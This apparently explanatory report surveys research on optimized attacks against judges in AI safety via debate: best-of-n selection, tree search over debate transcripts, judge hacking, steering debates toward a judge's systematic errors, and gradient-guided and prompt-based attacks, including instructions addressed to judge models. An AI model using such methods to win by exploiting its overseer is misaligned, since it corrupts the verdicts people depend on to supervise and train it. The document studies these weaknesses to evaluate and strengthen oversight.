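# Language-model judges as test subjects for optimized attacks on debate judging

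## Debate judges, attacks on them, and why models are used for the search

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge, usually weaker than either, decides which is right. Debate is meant to help a judge who could never have found the answer alone recognise it after each side has tried to expose the other's bad arguments. But if some arguments win whether or not they are true, training a system to win debates rewards it for finding them. To learn how serious this problem is, researchers first have to find such arguments themselves. They mostly use language models as judges for this, because the search takes many thousands of verdicts.

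### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules for debate as a zero-sum game. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

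The proposal rests on the claim that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast procedure H that reads a question q and some statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every reply y Bob could make: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. More rounds add more layers of "there is a statement such that for every reply". With enough rounds, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, while H alone could settle only far easier ones. However, the theorem assumes that the designer can choose H to suit the problem, whereas human and language-model judges are not chosen this way and have errors of their own.

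Consultancy is debate without an opponent. A single AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, and the judge may question it before deciding. A consultant assigned Bali would have no reason to mention the passport. Experimenters usually assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used consultancy as the baseline for their debates because the gap between the two conditions shows what the opponent contributes. Consultancy is also close to everyday use of AI. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

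### The verdict as a reward

Debate is mainly a training method, and in training the verdict becomes a score that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. One copy of a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, another copy criticises it, and a weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the solution, its writer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the shared model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

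That calculation does not use the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but deliberately kept it out of debate training, because the method is meant for questions that have none. Training therefore reinforces whatever raises the vote share, whether or not it is sound. Judge hacking occurs when a debater wins more often by exploiting the judge's errors and correctness does not improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) frames the issue in the same terms, as a question of whether debate gives a weak judge a better reward label than consultancy or the answer alone would.

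### The judge as a function

A debate judge can be written as a function J(q, t) that takes a question q and a transcript t and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a given side is right. Because the truth is not an input, two transcripts about the same question can get very different scores even though the right answer is the same for both, and an attacker exploits this difference.

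Experimenters measure J in several ways. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, makes the model judge answer with a single word and computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. Kenton and colleagues use the share of repeated votes. Khan and colleagues asked their human judges for a confidence between 5% and 95%. Where people give only a choice, J is the fraction who would choose a given side. J also depends on the procedure around the judge. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured one position on the page, so they ran each judgement twice with the debaters' order swapped. An attack that works on a single reading may fail against the average of two. J can also represent several judges working together. Sampura Research, a nonprofit working on human-AI oversight, counts any human, AI or hybrid system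 that assesses correctness as a judge, and the same notation covers a pipeline in which both people and models contribute to the verdict.

### What makes an argument an optimized attack

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Something similar works for debate. Four things define an optimized attack:

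- its objective, which is to raise J for the assigned side whatever the truth;
- its access to the judge, which may be query access (the attacker sees verdicts or scores) or white-box access (the attacker also has the judge model's weights and gradients, and can compute which changes of wording would raise the score);
- its search budget, meaning how many candidate arguments it tries and how many verdicts it collects;
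- the limits on what the debater may say.

The limits placed on debaters are easy to overlook, but they can greatly affect who wins. In a toy debate that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, two players see an image of a handwritten digit and the judge, a small image classifier, does not. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They cannot lie about a pixel but can choose which ones to show. Both players searched with full access to the judge, simulating 10,000 continuations before each move. Irving and colleagues tested two versions of the rules with the same classifier and search procedure. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of debates when the opponent had to name the false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the opponent could leave it open. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.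 Debates in natural language also have limits. Kenton and colleagues cap each critique at 50 to 150 words, and the debaters of Khan and colleagues can quote a story through a tool that marks whether the quotation is genuine.

The four parts deliberately leave out falsehood, because picking the most convincing of fifty arguments is the same operation whether the answer they support is true or false. An honest persuasive argument scores well because of whatever makes its side right, such as evidence the judge can check or a real flaw in the opponent's case. An optimized argument may score well for the same reason or for a different one, and reading it does not always show which.

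Arcadia Alignment gives an example in which a false calculation helped a judge reach the right verdict. A program uses a wrong formula to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The judge gave the program a 0.59 chance of being right after a weak critique and zero after a strong one. The strong critique offers a centre with two neighbours as a counterexample, where the formula gives 6, and claims the correct value is 4. The correct value is actually 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four on average to get from there to the other.

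An ordinary judge mistake also differs from an attack in that nobody selected the argument for its effect on the judge. Such mistakes are common enough to confuse an experiment. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges on candidate answers with and without an accompanying explanation. A plain explanation of a wrong answer lowered the rate at which the judges rejected that answer by 12.7 percentage points on average, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by 12.5. If a judge goes wrong after reading a persuasive text, the persuasion may therefore not have been the cause. An attack has to mislead the judge more than an ordinary plausible argument would. Asking for a persuasive argument is also not a search, because it tries only one candidate.

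### Giving both sides the same optimization

The text alone can't settle the matter, so the test has to look at outcomes. It applies the same optimization to the side defending the true answer and the side defending a false one, to see what decides the verdict. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge picks the true side in 70% of debates when neither side optimizes, 55% when only the false side does, and 85% when only the true side does. Optimization clearly influences this judge, but the result that matters for training is the one with both sides optimizing. If the judge still picks the true side 70% of the time, the two efforts cancel. If the figure rises to 80%, the search helps the true side more, and debate is working as its inventors hoped. If it falls to 60%, the false side has gained more by exploiting the judge than the true side has gained from the evidence.

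Khan and colleagues built this comparison into their scoring. Each debater argued for both right and wrong answers and received a separate rating for each on the Elo scale, which chess uses to measure strength from wins and losses. The gap between the two ratings measures the advantage of arguing for the right answer. In debate, the gap was wider with more optimization, while in consultancy, more optimization helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, made the same kind of comparison with human judges. Each rhetorical trick was used sometimes by the debater accusing a detective story's culprit and sometimes by the debater accusing an innocent suspect.

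Giving each side the same budget, such as fifty samples, may not optimize them equally, because the model may be better at arguing one side than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs, although arguing against those beliefs could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. Khan and colleagues suspect a related effect in their consultants, where models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so search has more room to improve the case for incorrect ones. A fair comparison therefore needs each side's score before optimization as well as after. It should also consider whether a future debater would tend toward honesty as much as the model in the experiment.

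### Why a high average accuracy is not enough

A judge who is right 99% of the time sounds safe. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains why that may be worth little. Irving was writing for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose own sketch of a safety case for debate had named systematic human error as a weak point. In the formal versions of debate, a large question breaks down into a tree of smaller ones. The debaters contest a path through the tree, and people answer only the small questions at its ends. Irving's assumption about those people, H, is that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ:

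Pr over x ∼ μ of [H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε

The difficulty is that μ could be the distribution of natural questions, which people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that reach them when trained debaters choose where the debate goes, which Irving calls the induced distribution. Accuracy on natural questions implies very little about accuracy on induced ones. If ε is 1%, a million natural questions may contain 10,000 that people get wrong, and a debater that has learned where those are can steer every debate towards them. People who are 99% accurate on natural questions would then be wrong in every debate.

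The protection weakens as the debater tries more arguments. Suppose that one in a hundred of a debater's possible arguments for a false answer would fool the judge, that the draws are independent, and that the debater can see the judge's scores. A single draw succeeds 1% of the time, which is the error rate that a test on unselected arguments would measure. With n draws, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten draws, 63% for a hundred and more than 99% for five hundred.

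The 2018 digit experiment was an early example of the effect. The judge's errors were scattered across pairs of digits when it saw random pixels, but successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 when a liar chose the pixels. A 5 easily passed for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which kept an honest player from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Overall accuracy was still much higher in the debates than on random pixels (88.9% against 59.4%), so a judge's average accuracy can improve while its failures become more predictable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same for AI-written safety research, where optimization pressure would leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

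Irving's partial remedy lets Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, reject people's answers to some questions as unreliable and replace them. The questions he rejects can make up at most ε of μ, so Alice wins only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. To keep Bob consistent, the protocol freezes a copy of him at the start, queries the copy about which questions it would reject, and checks on random draws from μ that it doesn't reject too many. The remedy assumes that μ is known and that ε bounds the errors.

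In the comments under the post, Wei Dai asked how ε could be determined. Many of the questions that people would have to answer have no source of correct answers to check against, so no experiment can measure how often people get them wrong. Dai also gave a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle answers questions about whether computer programs ever halt, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny share of the answers about all possible programs are relevant to the one being debated, so Bob could rewrite all of those and stay within the allowance.

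Irving's reply addressed how to choose ε but not the analogy. In some cases more resources produce better answers, for instance from teams with more expertise and time. Comparing ordinary answers with those helps estimate ε if μ is known, which Irving grants is hard. The other option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this one "isn't amazing". It finds the most caution that still allows progress, which may be less than safety requires. The comparison with better-resourced teams is more informative, but it misses any error that the experts share. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected to using a single error rate, because a tired or hurried person tends to err at random, while a manipulated person errs in the direction the manipulator wants.

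Dai's objection is much weaker when the judge is a model and the task has an answer key. Researchers can then run the search and count how often the judge is wrong on the transcripts it selects. Kenton and colleagues do this throughout training, tracking how well the judge's votes match the key. The result is an error rate on induced questions for one judge on one kind of task.

### What the search costs

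Models are also used because they cost less than human judges. For each question in its tree search, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, for a total of 50,000 complete transcripts. An open-weight model judged them in about half an hour on a single data-centre chip, for about $3. Liu and colleagues paid each human judge $4.50 for one verdict, plus $0.50 if it was correct, and expected the verdict to take 15 minutes.

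| Cost per question | Model judge | Human judges at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | $0.00006 | $4.50 |
| 50,000 verdicts | $3 | $225,000 |
| Generating the arguments | about $500 | about $500 |
| Total | about $503 | about $225,500 |

Judging by model is 75,000 times cheaper than human judging, but the whole search is only about 450 times cheaper, because a stronger and more expensive model writes the arguments, which accounts for almost all of the remaining cost. Arcadia Alignment ran its main experiments on 28 questions. At these rates, a search on that many questions would cost around $14,000 with a model judge and $6.3 million with human judges.

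The human figure is probably too low, because Liu and colleagues asked for opinions about detective stories, and people able to check computer programs or formal proofs would charge more. Time is also a constraint, since 50,000 verdicts at 15 minutes each would take 12,500 hours. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project, in more than a thousand hours of judging, which would cover about 13% of the tree for one question. They also used each story only once in their human experiments. A tree search would need many judgements on the same question, with 1,000 transcripts for each solution, and a person who had read one rebuttal of a critique would already be familiar with the debate when reading the other nineteen.

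People also return less information per verdict than model judges. The search depends on finding which of two arguments is slightly better, and a model judge's probabilities show that in a single pass. A person's choice is only one bit, so distinguishing an argument that convinces 60% of people from one that convinces 65% takes roughly 750 verdicts on each. Researchers also cannot get white-box access to a human judge.

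Human judges may also be open to optimized attacks. The original proposal expected that judging every debate would take too much human time, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. A debater trained that way is searching for arguments that win over a model of people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) measures training by the number of queries to human raters and designs protocols that need only a limited number of them. The same theory assumes that the debaters already know a good deal about human judgement from their earlier training. If so, a debater could test arguments against its own model of a human judge without requesting any human verdicts. How well those arguments would work on real people depends on transfer, the degree to which a result found on one judge holds for another.

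### Two inferences about people

A stand-in judge is a model judge used to learn about human judges. If a search finds arguments that fool the model, one might infer that people have the same weakness. If it finds none, one might infer that people would resist as well. These inferences need different evidence, so supporting one does not support the other.

A successful search produces a text that researchers can test on people. They can show people that text and an unoptimized argument for the same side, then count the verdicts. A few hundred verdicts are enough to detect a large effect, and they cost one or two thousand dollars at the rate above. The model has already done the expensive part by narrowing 50,000 candidates to a handful, and researchers quickly find out if they were wrong about how people would respond.

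If the search finds no argument that beats the model judge, there is nothing to test on people. That failure shows only that one method, with one budget and one set of limits, found no argument that beat one model. People may have weaknesses that the model lacks, and a search guided by the model's scores is not directed toward them. Some evidence already suggests that human and model judges respond to debate differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, an improvement that the weaker model judges did not share. People did better on those ordinary debates, but that does not guarantee they would do better on optimized ones. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda calls for testing oversight protocols on human participants. It cites earlier OpenAI studies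 in which dishonest debaters, without using a model judge to find their tactics, won with ambiguous wording or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

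## Best-of-n selection and tree search against a model judge

Best-of-n is the simplest way to search for an argument that fools a judge. An attacker asks a debater model for n arguments for one side of a question, shows each to the judge separately, and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training, only query access. Tree search extends the idea to a whole debate, where the value of an argument depends on how the opponent can reply.

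### The chance of finding a fooling argument

In the holiday debate, suppose the debater assigned Bali writes five opening arguments, and the judge's scores for Bali are 0.35, 0.41, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.29. The average is 0.41, so a typical argument loses. Best-of-5 keeps the fourth argument, and Bali wins, although the debater, the judge and the facts about Bali haven't changed.

The earlier calculation for one fooling argument in a hundred works for rarer ones too. If each argument for a false answer has an independent chance p of winning, the chance that at least one of n does so is

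1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and best-of-n wins whenever one does, because it keeps the top score. With p = 0.001, ten samples give about a 1% chance and a thousand give 63%. An ordinary test can easily miss a weakness this rare. A researcher who showed the judge 200 unselected arguments would see no failure at all 82% of the time.

The same formula also limits the attack. Since 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is never more than np, selection can make a given kind of argument at most n times as common as it is among the debater's unselected arguments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quantify the shift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples, 5.9 for a thousand, and only 10 for 60,000, the largest search they ran. If the judge's scores follow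 a bell curve, the best of ten arguments lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a thousand lies 3.2 above it, so a hundred times as many samples roughly doubles the gain.

### Every value of n from one pool

Testing how well a judge holds up under stronger selection requires results for many values of n. A researcher can get these from one pool of N arguments by scoring them, ranking them from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), and calculating what best-of-n would have picked from the pool. This avoids running a new search for each n.

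Imagine drawing n arguments from the pool, putting each one back before the next draw. The best of them has rank r or lower only if every draw lands at rank r or lower, which happens with probability (r/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the same quantity for rank r − 1 gives the probability that best-of-n selects exactly the argument of rank r:

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

For a pool of 50, the probabilities are as follows.

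| n | Top argument | Any of the top five | Any of the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | under 0.001% |

If each item in the pool is also labeled correct or incorrect, the accuracy of best-of-n is the sum of P(r) over the correct items. One pool is therefore enough to plot accuracy against n.

The estimate becomes noisier as n grows because fewer arguments carry much weight. At n = 10, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over nine or ten arguments, and at n = 20 the equivalent number is closer to five. The pool also caps the estimate, since no value of n can select an argument outside it.

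### When the score rises and accuracy doesn't

A rising score is a problem only if correctness doesn't rise too. Gao and colleagues studied this by replacing human judges with a large reward model, which scores text for quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then used best-of-n to find responses that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's scores also improved at first, but fell with enough selection. They fitted the large model's score as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the smaller model. This rises until d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose the formula using best-of-n with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000.

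Random noise alone would not cause the decline in accuracy. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is real on average, so stronger selection still improves quality. For quality to fall, something else must be happening, such as the judge's errors growing larger among the candidates it scores highest. Falling accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of exploitable errors than a large gap between score and accuracy.

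The achievable gain also depends on how much data the judge was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that it grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further search has no more information to use and risks making things worse. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the formula fitted the results closely. It applies most directly to judges trained to predict human verdicts, the kind planned in the original debate proposal, and less directly to a general language model that a researcher has only prompted to judge.

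In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a prompted judge of that kind, with no opposing debater. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. The same model then judged the programs without seeing the tests used to check whether they worked. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. Selecting from 16 widened the gap to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

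The formula for finding at least one fooling argument explains much of this. Zhou's judge either accepted or rejected each program, so the selected program was approved if the judge accepted any of the sixteen. Among programs for the same problem, those it accepted were hardly more likely to work than those it rejected. A larger judge from the same family did better but still had a gap of 38 points. The gap fell to 23 points when that judge had to write its own solution and then compare it with the candidate, which it could see throughout. The same instruction slightly widened the small judge's gap, from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

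A judge can also agree well with the truth across many questions but choose poorly among answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which every response was good or every response was bad. Choosing the top-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

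Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of pairs tied. Asking it to compare two responses directly recovered much of the lost information. In a test with two candidates, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Ties hinder attackers as well as honest selection. An attacker who can see fine-grained scores has more information to use, which is one reason to measure a judge by its token probabilities.

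### Searching a whole debate

Picking the best opening argument on its own ignores what the opponent will say about it. Arcadia Alignment dealt with this by searching the tree described earlier, after the judge had scored all 50,000 complete transcripts for a question. The search works backward from these scores:

1. For each critique, the proposer applies best-of-n to the 20 rebuttals, favouring high scores. This gives the critique an expected score.
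2. For each solution, the critic applies best-of-n to the 50 critiques, favouring low scores. The rank formula is the same with the order reversed.
3. The proposer applies best-of-n to the 50 solutions, using the values from step 2.
4. An answer key shows how often the selected solution is correct.

With unlimited selection from unlimited pools, this would find the solution a, critique c and rebuttal b given by

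maxₐ min_c max_b J(q, a, c, b)

which has the same alternating structure as the 2018 theory, where Alice needs a statement that survives every reply. Each player's budget can vary separately. Setting it to 1 switches off that player's selection, and the search simply averages over what the player wrote.

A small invented example shows how critiques can change the choice. Suppose there are two solutions, each with three critiques, and no rebuttals.

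| Solution | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The proposer selects the wrong solution without critiques but the correct one with them, because one critique identifies the bug. In this example, the critic's strongest critique gives a wider margin than a random one, but the ranking is the same.

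The proposer in this experiment has no assigned side. Correct and incorrect solutions go into the same pool, and the experiment measures which kind the judge's scores favour as selection increases. Arcadia Alignment's main measure is therefore the accuracy of the selected solution rather than the judge's accuracy. A judge that scored every solution too high would make many mistakes but still be useful if it scored correct solutions higher than incorrect ones.

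### What the tree search found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, as the judge. Arcadia Alignment repeated them with two other debaters (GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2) and two other judges (DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b). The 28 questions came from three sets:

- LiveCodeBench, which supplied ten programming problems;
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one;
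- miniF2F-Lean, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

All three have answers that a program can check, but the judge could not run anything. The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, so that each pool would contain both right and wrong solutions.

Without a critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate on LiveCodeBench but lowered its accuracy. This is judge hacking as defined earlier, and by the reasoning above, it is more than noise. On ARC-AGI, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. These puzzles may have been easier for the judge to check because it could see worked examples, whereas judging a program requires predicting how it would run on unseen inputs.

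Adding a critic lowered win rates and raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, and it also reduced judge hacking on Lean. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but on Lean it raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

The instructions for the Lean rebuttals suggest one possible reason. If the critic says a proof relies on a nonexistent lemma, the proposer is told to state the lemma's name and content and explain why it applies. A judge without access to the Lean library can't tell a real lemma from an invented one, so a confident rebuttal may undo a valid criticism. The experiment did not test this explanation.

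Longer debates also contain more text, so the gains might have come from the extra computation. To test this, the team gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate and removed the other rounds. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but extra thinking did better on Lean, which suggests that the Lean problems needed longer reasoning from the proposer more than criticism.

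### Why selecting the strongest critique added little

Optimizing the critic or the rebuttals made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three sets. This is surprising if debate works by making each side find the best available objection. It would mean that prompting the critic to object works about as well as searching for its best objection.

The unoptimized critic was stronger than it sounds. With its budget set to 1, the search averages the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution, so one misleading critique has little effect. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while searching them for the most damaging one had a minimal effect, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A proposer who faced a single random critique would get a much noisier score than in the "unoptimized" condition.

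The experiment also had little power to detect a small benefit. Stronger selection among critiques puts more weight on fewer of them, so noise grows along with any effect. The team resampled the LiveCodeBench questions, solutions and critiques to estimate the uncertainty, and could not tell whether the apparent gain was real.

The effects were clearer on individual questions. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, including the one with the random-walk program described earlier. In some critiques on these problems, the critic found an input on which the program failed, and in others it tried but didn't find one. Optimizing the critic lowered accuracy on another problem, where the task is to find the cheapest mix of two types of machine that gives a factory enough capacity. The faulty program is written as if the total cost falls to a single low point and then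 rises as more machines of one type are bought.

The strongest critique is right that the cost can have more than one low point, but its "concrete failing case" contains arithmetic mistakes and ends with an admission that the program handles the case correctly. A small example does make the program fail. Suppose the factory must process three items, one type of machine processes three and costs 10, and another processes one and costs 1. Three of the cheap machines cost 3, but the program skips that option and returns 10. Selection could not supply this example if none of the sampled critiques contained it. When a pool has no decisive evidence, selecting for the lowest score must favour critiques for other reasons, which may have little to do with whether the solution is wrong.

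The rules also required the critic to attack every solution, including the correct ones, and forbade it to concede. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead let the critic agree with the proposer, and both could win if the solution was right and the critic had recognised this. With that incentive, the critic would not always benefit from the lowest possible score, so the tree search would need a different rule for choosing moves.

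### An earlier version of best-of-n

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that best-of-n did not substantially change how often judges were right across nine sets of questions. The debater model, Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote either one argument per turn or four, from which it picked the one it considered most persuasive. Best-of-n was meant as a preview of training, so Kenton and colleagues called the result a "mildly negative sign" for training models through debate.

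That result is weak evidence that judges resist optimized arguments. An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being generated would appear among four candidates only 0.4% of the time. The selection also didn't use the judge's scores, so it could exploit the judge's weaknesses only as far as the debater guessed them. Both debaters had the same number of candidates, so their gains may have cancelled out, leaving accuracy unchanged even if selection made every argument more persuasive.

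The method was also greedier than tree search because it chose each turn without calculating how the opponent would answer. Khan and colleagues did use the judge's probabilities to choose among up to 16 candidates, but they put a placeholder where the opponent's argument would go. Arcadia Alignment's search scores a solution only after working out the replies to it. The two 2024 studies gave debaters fixed answers to defend and counted the judge's correct verdicts, whereas Arcadia Alignment measures whether selection leads the proposer to better answers.

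### How far the results reach

The judges in the tree search answered with a single word and no reasoning, which gave smooth scores from one pass through the model. A judge used in training would probably reason first. Arcadia Alignment tried this on LiveCodeBench, sampling a reasoning judge eight times per transcript. Accuracy rose in the setting where the proposer faced no critic, and the other results changed little. But eight votes give only nine possible scores, so ties of the kind Landesberg described become common.

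Twenty-eight questions is also a small sample, and the team had picked them for difficulty. In a second experiment, they used 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. The general pattern held, and rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI. Neither experiment covers questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a research plan is sound, which a critic can't settle with a counterexample. Debate is meant for questions like these, and a judge may be easier to mislead on them.

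To save money, the debaters wrote without reasoning privately first. Critics often suggested several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge may have stopped trusting the critic. A critic that reasoned before writing might do better, and selecting among its critiques might then matter more.

Deeper debates quickly become too expensive to search in full. One more turn with 20 options would produce a million complete transcripts per question and raise the cost from about $500 to around $10,000 at the same price per call. Searching only the promising branches would cost less, but the team could no longer calculate every combination of budgets from the same tree.

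Best-of-n also treats every question separately. Training changes the debater, so a trick that works on one question can spread to others, which a search within one question can't test. Best-of-n and training may still have similar effects. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave a similar relationship between the score being optimized and the score they cared about, although the second score peaked higher under reinforcement learning before it declined. They studied one model optimizing against a fixed scorer, and the relationship may differ when two debaters adapt to each other.

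The most basic limit of best-of-n is that it can select only from what the debater writes. An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing has about a 5% chance of being in a pool of 50. Some inputs that might fool a judge are far rarer. For example, a string of meaningless characters could raise a judge's score for reasons peculiar to that model, but a debater asked for a persuasive argument would almost never write one.

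## Gradient-guided attacks, and which attacks a person could read

A gradient-guided attack uses white-box access to the judge to find text that fools it, changing the text word by word. The result often makes no sense to people, so it can show how badly one model fails without showing anything about human judges. Other attacks on model judges use ordinary sentences, and some might work on people too.

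### What the gradient adds

The attacker starts by writing the goal as a loss, a number to make as small as possible. For a question q and a transcript t, the loss could be

L(t) = −log P(wrong verdict | q, t)

It is 2.3 when the judge assigns a 10% probability to the wrong verdict, 0.1 at 90%, and zero at 100%.

A model judge turns each word into a list of numbers and calculates its verdict from them. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to each number. These derivatives form the gradient, which the attacker uses to estimate how much the loss would fall if one word replaced another. The attacker ranks possible replacements by this estimate, runs the judge on the most promising ones, keeps those that lower the loss, and repeats.

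The gradient greatly reduces the number of verdicts an attacker needs. If an argument has 100 words and each could become any of 50,000 others, there are five million possible one-word changes. Trying them all would take a hundred times as many verdicts as Arcadia Alignment's tree search used on a question. The gradient can rank all five million with about as much compute as a few verdicts. But the ranking is rough, because a derivative describes the effect of very small changes and swapping a word is a large one, so the attacker still has to test the top-ranked changes on the judge.

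An attacker can't compute derivatives of a human judge's verdict, and estimating the ranking of changes from verdicts alone would take far too many of them. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 750 verdicts per argument, as estimated earlier, so testing five million changes would take almost four billion. Most one-word changes would have an effect much smaller than five points, which would take even more verdicts to detect.

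Researchers use white-box attacks to test the worst case for one model. Best-of-n is more limited to text a debater would write, so a failed white-box search is better evidence that the judge is robust, although a different search might still succeed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) shows how much a weaker test can miss. Against a classifier that decides whether an AI system's response is harmful, a search through a fixed list of text additions reversed 1 of 15 correct verdicts, while a gradient-guided search reversed 21 of 30.

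The second search could also write new text, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) isolated the gradient's contribution in attacks on AI agents and found that random word changes worked about as well as gradient-guided ones.

### How far attacks moved model judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defences on 13 judge models. The judges included small open-weight models, models trained specifically to judge, and larger systems such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included translation, summarization, programming, logic and mathematics.

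For each task, a model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and the team checked by hand that it was poor. In one kind of test, the judge scored this answer alone, and an attack succeeded if it raised the score by more than any real improvement in the answer could explain. In the other, the judge compared the answer with a good one, and an attack succeeded if the judge failed to choose the good one.

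The most effective attack combined several fixed tricks, including instructions addressed to the judge, and used no search. On translation, it succeeded 95% of the time when the judge scored a single answer and 51% of the time when the judge compared two. The 95% figure counts any rise in score, however small. Comparing two answers is closer to debate, where the judge must choose a side, but in a debate the opponent could also point out the trick.

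Attacks could succeed often but change scores only modestly. Across seven attacks, GPT-5's scores rose 83% of the time, but the average shift was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale after correcting for changes in quality. For gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, the figures were 92% and 2.6 points. Models trained to judge were, on average, no harder to attack than general-purpose ones.

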